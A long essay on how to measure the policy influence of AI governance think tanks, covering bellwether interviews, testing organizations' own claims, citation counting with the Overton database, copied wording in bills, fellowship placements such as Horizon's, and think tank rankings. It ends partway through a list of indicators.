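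Bellwether interviews, which the Harvard Family Research Project developed for evaluating advocacy, test whether an issue has reached influential people. The evaluator chooses perhaps ten or twenty well-placed officials, journalists and business leaders, many with no special connection to the issue. She tells them the broad subject, such as technology policy, but not the particular issue or whose work she is judging. She asks which problems they expect government to take up and whose advice they trust, and raises the issue herself only at the end. It is much better evidence if an official brings up incident reporting unprompted than if he agrees, when asked, that it is important.

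The method requires few interviews, but senior people are hard to book, and the evaluator needs a round of interviews before the work starts as a baseline. In a field as small as AI governance, some interviewees will guess who is behind the questions. The method also cannot show what caused a change. Interviews with Senate staff in October and December 1991 would have shown how much concern about Soviet weapons had risen, but not whether Carter or Mikhailov had caused the increase.

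### Testing what AI governance research organizations say about themselves

IAPS and GovAI wrote their own accounts of 2025, and both accounts include claims an evaluator can test. IAPS's claim that two bills "incorporate" its research is a claim about the bills' text. For the Chip Security Act, the hoop test is whether IAPS had published or shared its proposal for verifying chip locations before the sponsors' staff first wrote it down. Even if it had, CSET's similar work could have been the source. A smoking gun would be a definition, technical detail or mistake that appeared only in IAPS's work before the bill, or an email from an aide asking IAPS for wording. IAPS's review names the bills but offers no evidence of this kind, so the claim is plausible but unproved.

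The whistleblower bill has an even stronger rival explanation. An aide who wanted to reward people for reporting chip smuggling could have modelled the bill on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has paid informants a share of the penalties it collects since 2010. Similarities between the bill and an IAPS proposal are therefore weak evidence of influence unless the securities programme lacks them.

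GovAI's claim to a vice-chair's role in drafting the EU's code of practice is easy to confirm because the appointment is public. Like Carter's presence at the drafting, the appointment shows access to the text, but not what the vice-chair changed. The drafters published three drafts before the final version of July 2025, so an evaluator could take a measure that GovAI researchers had recommended earlier, find the draft where it first appears, and check who else had asked for it. The evaluator should set aside whatever the EU's AI Act already required, because any competent drafter would have included it. GovAI's feedback to companies on their safety frameworks is harder to test because only GovAI and the companies can compare the versions before and after its comments.

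Accounts of influence can be easier to check than these. The Energy for Growth Hub, an energy think tank founded by Todd Moss, publishes stories that name the decision, the decision-maker and the allies involved. One concerns the US Development Finance Corporation, which lends and invests in poorer countries. The Hub states that Moss and a board member first proposed the agency, and that Congress based the law on their blueprint. The claim to be first can be put to a hoop test, because one earlier proposal would refute it. For the second claim, comparing the blueprint with the statute could supply a smoking gun. The Hub's staff also point out that a distinctive name makes an idea easier to trace. If a funder allocates money by the "Modern Energy Minimum", the Hub's own measure, there is little doubt about where it came from.

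AI governance research organizations could make their claims just as testable with little effort. They could keep a dated log of every recommendation, including the ones that failed, and record which officials received it and any drafts or replies they sent back. Much of that material would be too sensitive to publish, but an outside evaluator could read it in confidence and interview the officials named in it.

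## Citations in legislation and official documents

Counting how often official documents cite an organization takes much less work than reconstructing how a single decision was made, and it can cover millions of documents. The count is a proxy indicator, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for influence.

### How a database finds citations

Most large studies of these citations use Overton, a database that a London company of the same name launched in 2019. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, describe how it works; Adie founded the company. Software crawls the websites of governments, intergovernmental organizations, think tanks and charities, and collects anything written mainly for or by policymakers. This includes white papers, draft bills, parliamentary transcripts and think tanks' own briefs, but leaves out most company documents, such as AI developers' safety frameworks.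 The software then looks for references in five steps, according to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*:

1. Split the text into chunks, usually paragraphs.
2. Score each chunk for signs of a reference, such as an author's name, italics, a journal title or "et al."
3. If the score is high enough, pick out the title, source and year.
4. Search for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and in Overton's own collection of policy documents.
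5. Accept a result if it is similar enough to the original paragraph.

Overton would rather miss a reference than match it wrongly. For scholarly works, it aims to find at least 80 percent of references and to have at least 98 percent of its matches be correct. If official documents contained 100 references to an institute's journal articles, a system that just met both targets would report about 82 matches, 80 of them correct. Overton says it finds at least 95 percent of references to journal articles in most English-language sources.

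AI governance research organizations may do worse than that, because much of what they publish isn't in journals. Overton can match a report that isn't in Crossref only if Overton has indexed it as a policy document. Many AI papers also appear first as preprints on arXiv, which registers its identifiers with a different agency, so by this rule a reference to the preprint would go unmatched. An organization could raise its count by registering its reports with Crossref.

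The choice of database matters too. In *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy*, Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann (2025) could not establish how Overton decides which organizations count as policy sources. They cite a comparison in which Overton covered 1,476 sources and Altmetric, a rival service, covered 471, but only 109 appeared in both.

Overton has also grown quickly. It held about 4.5 million documents in 2021, and *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026) reports more than 21 million in 2026. An organization's citation count may therefore double over those years without any gain in influence. Comparing the organization with similar ones over the same years guards against mistaking the database's growth for influence.

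### Which documents contain references

Most official documents cite nothing that Overton's software can identify. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 7.4 percent of the government documents cited another policy document and 4.7 percent cited scholarly work, compared with 38 and 31 percent of think tank documents. Documents on legal topics cited scholarly work least. Some of the gap arises because the software works best on Western reference styles and misses many references in Japanese and Chinese.

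References tend to appear in documents that explain or justify something, such as committee reports on bills and impact assessments of proposed rules, and in hearing records, which reproduce what witnesses said and submitted. Statutes seldom cite sources, and when they do refer to another document, it is usually another law or a technical standard. Haunschild and colleagues traced 43,413 articles from 41 journals of public policy and administration. About 30 percent of the articles had at least one citation in a policy document, but documents that record actual decisions typically contained few citations. They concluded that impact becomes harder to measure the closer one gets to the decision.

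Hearing records cause a further problem because think tank staff write some of the text in them. If an IAPS researcher testifies to a Senate committee and cites two IAPS papers, the committee publishes a government document with two references to IAPS. The invitation is evidence that the committee paid attention, but the two citations add nothing to it. The *University Policy Impact Census*, from the Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative at Penn State, also uses Overton but leaves out testimony, think tank documents and opinion pieces, which makes its count lower but more informative.

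### What the American data show

In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) used Overton to study about 2 million policy documents published from 1998 to 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies in the US. They divided the roughly 81,000 policy documents that government bodies cited into those that cited at least one scientific publication and those that cited none. When government bodies cited a document without scientific references, it usually came from another government body, whereas the documents they cited with scientific references came most often from think tanks. This second pattern was especially strong in Congress.

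Kim and colleagues take this to mean that governments rely on think tanks for scientific expertise. The result may come partly from how they sorted the documents, because think tank documents are much more likely than government documents to cite science. If officials cited 100 government documents and 20 think tank documents without caring whether any of them cited science, about five of the government documents and six of the think tank documents would have scientific references, at the worldwide rates that Murat and colleagues found. Think tanks would then lead the scientific category even though officials cited them only a fifth as often. Officials may well have wanted the science, but citation counts can't show whether they did.

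Think tanks look less important in a broader count. *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) examined 1.2 million government documents published from 2000 to 2024, which cited about 740,000 different policy documents. Government agencies wrote 80 percent of the cited documents, intergovernmental organizations 11 percent, and think tanks and other organizations the remaining 9 percent.

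Which think tanks Congress cites depends partly on which party controls it. Kim and colleagues analysed about 33,000 House committee documents and 16,000 Senate ones, controlling for subject and trends over time. Committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic majorities and right-leaning ones more under Republican majorities. The pattern was stronger in the House, where Democratic majorities also cited right-leaning think tanks less. A left- or right-leaning institute can therefore gain or lose citations after an election without any change in the quality of its work.

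Think tanks also tend to cite others on their own political side. Among about 52,000 citations between think tanks, those within the same side were about five times as common as those between left and right. Left-leaning institutes cited their own side about ten times as often as the other, and right-leaning ones more than twice as often. Overton includes think tank documents, so an institute's citation total may come largely from its allies unless analysts filter those documents out. Institutes on both sides cited non-ideological ones such as RAND more when the documents drew on science. This doesn't show that citing science attracts readers from the other side, since less partisan subjects may attract more scientific work.

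All these American data end on 13 September 2021, before most AI governance research organizations were active and more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data include RAND, but cover its work on every subject, not just AI. The findings are a reasonable guide to how Congress treats think tanks in general, but they contain almost nothing about who supplied the ideas in the AI bills of the past few years.

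### What a citation can mean

An official may cite a paper after using it, for example by taking a number or a proposal from it, or may cite it as what Haunschild and colleagues call "window dressing" for a decision already made. They point out that citation counts can't distinguish the two. They also describe a 2004 survey of government staff by Amara, Ouimet and Landry, in which 40 percent rated university research at least moderately important for direct use in policy, and 52 percent did so for symbolic use, where the evidence serves to advance a political argument.

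Some citations are courtesies, as when a committee lists everyone who sent in evidence or mentions a report because its author testified. Others are rebuttals, which are common in US federal rulemaking. When an agency issues a regulation after inviting public comment, it must respond to the significant comments, and its published explanation often names organizations whose requests it refused. An organization that the Commerce Department turned down ten times could therefore be cited more often than one that changed a rule in a single meeting. The Penn State census counts supportive and critical citations alike.

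The best way to tell these cases apart is to read the passage around each citation. Overton tries to find these passages automatically but skips ambiguous cases. It doesn't try when a document marks its references with bare numbers, which Overton says its software can't distinguish from other numbers in the sentence. A person could read all the passages for an organization with 60 official citations in a day or two, so there seems to be little reason for a funder to accept the total without asking for this.

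Some evidence supports using citation counts to measure policy impact. Szomszor and Adie compared policy citations with the policy outcomes that British researchers had reported to their funders, and found that the two agreed. They also compared citations with the scores that expert panels gave to universities' accounts of their impact in a 2014 national assessment, and found a correlation in some disciplines. The second check is not fully independent, because many of those accounts included policy citations as evidence. Both checks concern universities, which have far more publications than any AI governance research organization. Citations made out of courtesy or to rebut a paper may average out in large numbers, but an institute with a dozen citations can't rely on that.

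Researchers at the United Nations University reach a similar view in *Following research into the halls of power*, their account of testing Overton on their own work. They treat citations as strong evidence of reach and uptake in aggregate but modest evidence for any single document. They also counted the documents that cite the documents citing their research. This second layer was many times larger than the first. An organization could report this larger figure as its reach, but most of the officials behind those citations may never have heard of the original paper.

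### Copied wording

Bills often borrow language without crediting the source. Text-reuse detection looks for this by comparing bills with other texts. It typically begins with a quick search for bills that share unusual phrases with a model bill, a ready-made draft that an interest group offers to legislators. A slower program then lines up each bill with the model bill word by word, adding points for matches and subtracting them for changes and gaps, so a copied passage still scores highly after light editing. Finally, the analyst discards stock legal phrases and reads the highest-scoring pairs.

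In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation that used software to compare nearly a million bills with model legislation. It found that over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts, and more than 2,100 of those became law. In a 2014 study of model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a pro-business group, political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators relied on them most when they lacked the time and staff to write their own. Counting citations would have missed nearly all of this copying, because legislators have no reason to cite the model bills they copy.

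Matching wording in two texts does not show which was the source, or whether both drew on a third. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses the same number. A think tank report that recommended this threshold in 2024 would match the law, but the drafters could have taken the figure from the order. Dates and shared mistakes can help identify the source, as they do in process tracing.

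The method also works best for organizations that write legal text. AI governance research organizations mostly publish recommendations in ordinary prose, which an aide or a legislative lawyer has to turn into a bill. A paper might urge companies to tell the government quickly when something goes badly wrong, while the bill might require a covered developer to notify the relevant office of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. The two share almost no wording, so the software would find no match even if the aide had worked directly from the paper.

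### Counting citations of AI governance research organizations

No AI governance research organization appears to publish a count of its official citations along with the dates and method behind it. GovAI describes its 2025 policy work through events, advice and appointments, without giving a count. The nearest equivalent comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, which lists official bodies that cite its work on AI. One entry, a European Commission website describing the 2024 revision of the OECD's Recommendation on AI, clearly refers to a particular text. Another, a Commission page about its collaboration with the OECD on monitoring AI, is evidence of a partnership but does not show that the Commission used any particular finding.

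A think tank could produce a better count of its citations in a few days. It would set a fixed list of its publications and a date range, then search for its name and for each publication's title and identifier. After removing duplicates, testimony by its own staff and documents by other think tanks, it would read each remaining passage and report separately how many used its work, mentioned it in passing or rejected it. Running the same search for a comparable organization would show whether the result was unusual.

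Mistakes are easy to make even then. The UNU researchers started from a public catalogue of their publications that turned out to be missing several of their institutes. They also once searched Overton with a filter that didn't exist. Instead of reporting an error, Overton returned about 27 million documents, essentially its whole database.

Searching for the acronym CSET can produce false positives. Overton's search for mentions matches plain text, and the UNU researchers found that short acronyms picked up unrelated passages. Besides the Georgetown think tank, CSET stands for the California Subject Examinations for Teachers, which many of the state's teachers take to qualify. California is one of Overton's largest government sources, with more than 93,000 documents in January 2023. A careless count would treat any of them that mention the tests as evidence that California's government follows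 the think tank's work. Searching for the full name would remove these documents but miss any that refer to the think tank only by its acronym.

The Nunn-Lugar Act shows how a citation search can produce a false negative. The Act's list of dangers closely matches Nunn's summary of the Harvard study, but the Act doesn't cite the study, so a program that extracted references from the statute would miss it. Nunn named the study in the Senate debate, so a search of the debate could find it. Overton would be a poor place to look because it mainly covers documents published since 2009. Text-reuse software might detect the connection if the study's own wording is as close to the Act's as Nunn's summary was.

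Some meetings are held under rules that would prevent an official from naming the source of an idea heard there. In September 2025, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, held a closed discussion among 10 to 15 experts about Britain's position in AI. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Influence that produces few citations is probably most common in security policy. Overton warns that its data favour subjects that governments tend to settle in public, such as health and the economy, and may under-represent think tanks that are influential on subjects settled in private, such as defence. Much AI governance work concerns export controls on chips or the protection of AI systems from foreign spies, and these subjects are closer to defence than to health. An organization working on them could have considerable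 influence but few citations, and a funder that ranked its grantees by citations would tend to move money away from it.

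## Placing staff and fellows in government

An organization that officials rarely cite may still have a former researcher writing rules at the Commerce Department. AI governance research organizations and their funders therefore also count placements, meaning staff, alumni or funded fellows who take government posts. Placements are easy to verify and closer to policy decisions than published papers are. But they are still a proxy for impact, and a list of names and job titles doesn't show what would have happened without the organization.

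### How a placement is meant to produce influence

The most obvious contribution is expertise. When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for a dedicated AI staffer in October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to have anyone on their personal staff who worked only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). In other offices one aide handles AI along with several other subjects, and most technical knowledge comes from committee staff. An aide who knows how companies train and test models can quickly judge whether a lobbyist's objection to a bill is serious.

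A government post also lets an aide see drafts before the public does and know which week a decision will be made, so she can ask a think tank for an answer in time to use it. She may also write the text herself. In an example from outside AI, the American Nuclear Society's *Former Congressional Fellows talk about the Hill* reports that one of the society's fellows helped draft the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on licensing nuclear reactors. Another worked on it in 2023, and a third helped with its final passage.

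Finally, placements build networks that can outlast any one job. The co-founder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that places fellows in government, previously worked at CSET. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, later became chief executive of RAND and sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board, and RAND has taken Horizon fellows, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. People with such ties can pass on a draft or recommend a candidate without leaving a record.

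### The Horizon fellowship and its numbers

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had the idea for its fellowship while recruiting for CSET. Some applicants were engineers and scientists who knew the technology but had no policy experience, and hiring them seemed risky. He described the fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking. They and potential hosts then interview each other. If both sides agree, Horizon pays for the fellow to work full time for one or two years in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

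In 2023 most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said that Horizon avoided paying more because it wanted people who would later accept a government salary. By 2026 the range was $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a notice at Rutgers, and the programme was open to senior candidates. Choosing people who are content with public pay should help Horizon keep its fellows in public service, but those people were also more likely to enter it anyway.

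The Horizon Institute for Public Service's published fellow totals have risen steadily. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors written while Antony Blinken was Secretary of State, reports more than 50 fellows placed. The institute put the total since 2022 at more than 80 in an early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Its call for the 2027 cohort, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni and reports that over 90 percent move into policy roles.

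Some of these posts are outside government. Horizon counts a year at a think tank such as Brookings as a placement, and "policy roles" is broader than public service. Horizon now also runs a Career Accelerator, which offers up to $100,000 per participant for things like relocation, courses or an unpaid policy job, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). Funders should ask whether new totals include people whom Horizon helped only in this way.

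GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows who spent three months in a research programme, each on a supervised project, rather than in government posts. GovAI's figure of about 60 percent in longer-term jobs a year later covers AI governance work of any kind, so comparing it with Horizon's 90 percent does not show that Horizon is the better programme.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends Horizon because it thinks the government badly lacks technical staff. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs enter government, where hiring is slow and the pay is lower. Founders Pledge also cites Horizon's strong team and bipartisan advisory board, and thinks new donations could expand the programme rather than just replace other funders' money. Its researchers interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy. Every fellow had found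 a host, everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, and all the fellows interviewed felt Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service.

The perfect placement rate shows, unsurprisingly, that offices want free expert help. The retention figure covered only the earliest fellows, and Founders Pledge says it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The only evidence about what would have happened without the fellowship comes from interviews with fellows, and nobody reports having asked rejected applicants what they did instead. Fellows have reason to be grateful to Horizon and can only guess what they would have done if it had turned them down.

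A count of placements does not separate three things a funder needs to know: whether the person would have entered government anyway, whether someone similar would otherwise have held the post, and whether holding it changed a decision.

### Would the fellow have entered government anyway?

A fellowship might admit 100 finalists, 70 of whom are in public service two years later. If 50 of those 70 would have entered public service anyway, the programme added 20 careers. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per fellow, the programme costs $20 million. That is about $286,000 for each fellow in public service, but $1 million for each career added.

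The table compares this fellowship with two other hypothetical fellowships of the same size and cost, and the one with the highest retention may have made the least difference.

| Fellowship | In public service with it | Without it | Careers added | Cost per added career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 | 50 | 20 | $1 million |
| Admits committed policy graduates | 90 | 85 | 5 | $4 million |
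| Admits engineers new to policy | 40 | 10 | 30 | $0.67 million |

An annual report would make the policy graduates' programme look more than twice as successful as the engineers' one.

Only the "without it" column, which covers what would have happened without the placement, is hard to fill in. The best evidence comes from *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a study by The People Lab at Harvard. The researchers used professional profiles to follow more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships (the Presidential Management Fellows Program, the Public Rights Project, Govern for America and Foster America) for up to 19 years, and compared fellows with finalists who had not taken part.

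The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. For example, if the share of fellows working in government rose from 20 to 75 percent and the share of finalists rose from 20 to 45 percent, the estimated effect would be 55 minus 25, or 30 percentage points. Those shares are invented, but the researchers did find an effect of 30 points in the year after the fellowship ended. The effect shrank afterwards, though fellows were still significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting the fellowship. The researchers found no clear evidence that fellows were more likely to have a job or less likely to be in graduate school. Finalists more often worked in universities, consulting, law firms, banks or software companies.

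So fellowships can change careers a lot, but it is much less certain that the effect is 30 points at Horizon. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between the two groups, but selectors may have picked the people whose interest in government was growing fastest. In the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a finalist becomes a fellow only when an agency offers a job, so the agencies' preferences affect who ends up in which group. That job can also become permanent, whereas a Senate office that wants to keep its Horizon fellow has to find a salary for her. These points suggest a smaller effect at Horizon. However, the effect could be larger because Horizon recruits people who could earn far more in the private sector, and more of them might have gone there without the fellowship. If the effect were 30 points and 90 of every 100 fellows stayed in policy, 60 would have been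 in policy without Horizon.

Horizon could estimate its own figure but has not published one. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, including Horizon's fellowship, found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else, or specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two had published the response rate to the survey behind their claims, and one a full cost per outcome. The programmes that discussed counterfactual impact relied on asking participants. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, was among the most open of them, yet fewer than half of its alumni answered its survey. Of those who did, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that committed may well have entered the field without the programme.

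All 17 programmes turn away most applicants, score them and have their contact details, so the auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design. It could work like this:

1. Take the scores that the programme gave its applicants, and the score above which it admitted them.
2. Choose an outcome, such as working full time in the field eighteen months after the decision.
3. Look up that outcome for everyone near the cutoff, using public career profiles instead of a survey.
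4. Check whether the share with the outcome jumps at the cutoff. Someone who scored 79 is probably about as able as someone who scored 80, so a jump is likely to be the effect of the programme.

A regression discontinuity would take little extra work, because the scores already exist and no applicant has to be treated differently. But many programmes take only a dozen to 60 people at a time, so the auditor suggests pooling several programmes or, failing that, comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed. Even this simpler comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent, or about 40 to detect a rise of 30 points. Horizon, with some 100 fellows and alumni, could probably run the simpler comparison now, but a regression discontinuity needs several times as many people.

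The auditor, who was new to AI safety, offered several caveats. The programmes are small and fast-moving, and few of their staff are trained in evaluation. Applicants gave their data for a selection decision, so programmes would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis to study what happened to them. The result would apply only to people near the cutoff. This matters if, as staff from other programmes argued in reply, a few outstanding fellows account for most of a programme's value. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, which is plausible but untested.

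A programme's impact may have been evaluated even if no evaluation has been published. A member of MATS's staff said that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times without sharing the results. The funder may therefore know more than the public does, but outsiders can't check its conclusions and other donors can't use them.

### Would someone similar have held the post?

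Placing an extra person in government does not necessarily benefit the government. If the 20 added careers in the example began in ordinary vacancies, agencies would have filled most of those vacancies with the next candidate. Suppose that candidate would have been just as good in 15 cases. The programme then improved five posts, and the cost per improved post rises to $4 million.

A fellow whose salary comes from outside government may hold a post that would not otherwise exist. According to the Washington Examiner, a 1970 federal law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people working in government. House members seem to have had no personal staff who worked only on AI, so a fellow who does is probably an addition. Zwetsloot gave a similar example from the Department of Health and Human Services, where a fellow helped run the programme that sent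 out free Covid tests and masks, in a new office that might have struggled to find staff. Zwetsloot directs the fellowship programme, so this account is not independent, but an evaluator could check it by asking the office how long its other vacancies stayed open.

Horizon is not the only supplier of fellows. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes a programme that places technologists in Congress every year, some of whom become congressional staff. An office that didn't get a Horizon fellow might have got one from TechCongress, or found the money to hire someone itself, as Moran planned to do. A steady supply of free fellows makes such hiring less urgent, and Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are no long-term substitute for permanent expertise in government.

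The auditor suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. The survey would be short, but it would work less well with hosts who hope to receive another free fellow next year, since they have a reason to call the current one irreplaceable.

Matheny left CSET in 2021 for a senior White House post in technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, who had also worked at CSET, later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. These posts carry real power and candidates for them may differ greatly, so who gets the job can matter a great deal. But CSET's role in the two appointments is doubtful. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, before he founded CSET, and would have been a strong candidate without it. CSET may have contributed through the research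 that he and Buchanan took with them into government, which a count of alumni in the White House does not measure.

Placements in Congress can also end suddenly. The majority party hires most committee staff, so a change of control in the House replaces many of the people who know the most about AI. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Having fellows in both parties' offices gives Horizon some protection against a change of control, which a think tank with ties to only one party lacks.

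### Did holding the post change a decision?

A fellow may fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty and still have no effect on policy, for example if the senator she works for never reads her memos. The Washington Examiner found two fellows whose published profiles mention export controls. One had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles describe what the fellows worked on, but not whether their work changed any rule.

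The paper's most specific case concerns Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers give American customers priority over foreign ones when selling their most advanced chips. Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China while the fellow was there. His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

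The fellow had the opportunity to influence the bill, so the claim that she or he did so passes a hoop test. A strong rival explanation is that Banks's office already wanted to write a bill about chips and asked for a fellow who understood them. Banks was a prominent critic of China before he reached the Senate. Dated drafts would help to decide between the two explanations, especially if one showed who first proposed priority for American customers. The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final act, so the placement did not change the law that year even if the fellow wrote the whole measure.

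Claims by senior figures are no easier to test. Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that the organization's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. He had left the White House the year before, so he was well placed to know. But "informed" means only that the analyses contributed, and he was speaking to his own staff.

### Donor-funded fellows and the charge of undue influence

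The same placements worry critics. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune (2023), the fellows were close to a network that pressed Washington to concentrate on AI's long-term risks, and critics feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules. The Washington Examiner reported in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had provided $2.9 million to start Horizon, and that Good Ventures, the foundation of the couple behind Open Philanthropy, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Both donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Trump administration was openly attacking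 the movement over AI "doom".

The Washington Examiner also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress, potentially to write laws about its own field, and called this a conflict of interest. Some fellows have come from large AI companies, and Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. But the fellows' work on export controls fits poorly with Stretton's description, because such controls reduce chipmakers' sales. Concern about the influence of philanthropic donors with strong views on AI is more plausible than concern about industry influence.

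Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have a wide range of views, and that the host organization decides what each fellow does. It does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot had earlier said that Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship.

This answers the charge that donors give fellows instructions, for which neither article offers evidence. It is a weaker answer to the concern that donors gain influence through selection. A donor who cares about catastrophic risks from AI can pay for fellowships in AI and biotechnology, and people with similar concerns will be more likely to hear of them and apply, without anyone having to tell a fellow what to think. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments, which is good evidence that they don't all agree. A source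 close to Horizon also described a wide range of opinions among the fellows, but knew this only from socializing with them. The balance between Republican and Democratic offices is not relevant here, since people in both parties support export controls.

Funders and critics both treat the number of fellows placed as a measure of influence, but they disagree about whether that influence is good. Founders Pledge took 50 placements to mean that officials in 50 places would understand the technology better, while critics object that a donor with an interest in the outcome paid the fellows' salaries. If most fellows would have worked in policy anyway and did only what their hosts wanted, both sides have overestimated the programme. Horizon's assurance that hosts direct the work should reassure critics, but it should also lower the expectations of donors who hope for particular laws. Donors who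 don't want fellows to push in any direction could still give for the reason Founders Pledge offers, that officials who understand the technology are less likely to regulate it too much or too little.

Horizon could help to establish which reading is closer to the truth. Presumably some offices interview fellows and don't get one. An evaluator could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions from these offices with those from offices that did get a fellow, before and after the placements. If only the host offices moved towards the donors' concerns, that would support the critics. Horizon's account would look right if the hosts pursued the same aims as before with fewer technical mistakes.

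## Rankings, surveys and other indicators of reputation

Citations and placements at least record something that officials did, while other indicators record what people think of an organization, how much attention it attracts, or what it claims for itself. Funders and journalists like these other indicators because they are cheap and cover hundreds of organizations at once. Most were designed for think tanks in general, so they give little coverage to AI governance research organizations.

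### Ranking by vote

The best-known ranking was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann of the University of Pennsylvania started in 2006. As McGann (2021), in *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report*, explains, the fifteenth edition took three rounds:

1. McGann's team asked more than 8,100 think tanks and about 12,800 journalists, donors and policymakers for nominations. Any think tank with ten nominations went onto the ballot, and the previous year's top-ranked ones went on automatically.
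2. Peers and experts ranked the candidates in an online survey.
3. Panels of specialists reviewed the results and made the final choices.

McGann's team invited 44,992 people and institutions, and 3,974 of them, just under 9 percent, completed all or some of the survey. Most of its 60 questions asked for a ranked list. Respondents spent 16 minutes on average, which is about 16 seconds per question for anyone who answered them all in that time. McGann encouraged voters to weigh more than two dozen criteria, from the quality of a think tank's leadership to its effect on a country's quality of life, but nobody scored the think tanks on these criteria.

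Two categories related to technology policy, one for science and technology think tanks and one, added in 2019, for think tanks "on the cutting edge" of AI research. On the 2020 AI list, which has 54 places, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that then housed GovAI, ranked 17th and RAND ranked 27th. The list also includes company laboratories such as Samsung's, which are not think tanks in any ordinary sense. It lists Google DeepMind twice, at 18 and 32, and a Paris research institute as American. CSET, then a year old, appeared on an unranked list of the best new think tanks.

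The main lists also contain mistakes and oddities. McGann named the Japan Institute of International Affairs the top think tank in the world for 2020, yet it came third on his list of the best think tanks outside the United States. That list also includes the Urban Institute, which is American. A think tank that came first in a category three years in a row was left out of that category for the next three years, so an organization could be missing because voters rated it poorly or because they had repeatedly ranked it first.

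Clark and Roodman (2013), in *Measuring Think Tank Performance*, report that most experts who had written about McGann's think tank index disliked it. Critics complained that his definition of a think tank was vague, that outsiders did not know who voted, and that his team made errors in the tally. They also doubted that any expert could compare thousands of such different institutions. A voter who has never read an institute's work can still recognize its name, so the votes probably measure fame more than anything else. Voters in the category for "most significant impact on public policy" did not have to name any policy that an institute had affected.

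McGann conceded that bias was impossible to remove entirely, that he worked without a budget, staff or field research, and that a place on his list was not an endorsement. Forbes (2021) praised his openness about the method. McGann also noticed that think tanks usually listed their outputs when he asked about their impact.

McGann died in November 2021, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *James McGann, International Studies*. In the Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program's *Obituary — Dr. James G. McGann*, the programme's board vowed to continue his work, but the 2020 edition of his think tank index appears to have been the last. An organization that still advertises its place in the index is citing votes from six years ago.

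### Ranking by count

Clark and Roodman worked at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that appeared in McGann's rankings, and they wanted to see whether a few weeks of data collection could improve on votes. They set out to measure public profile, meaning how much attention a think tank attracts, and made no claim to measure influence on policy. For 18 American think tanks they collected five numbers:

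- followers on Facebook and Twitter;
- website traffic;
- the number of other sites linking to the think tank's website;
- mentions in the news during 2012;
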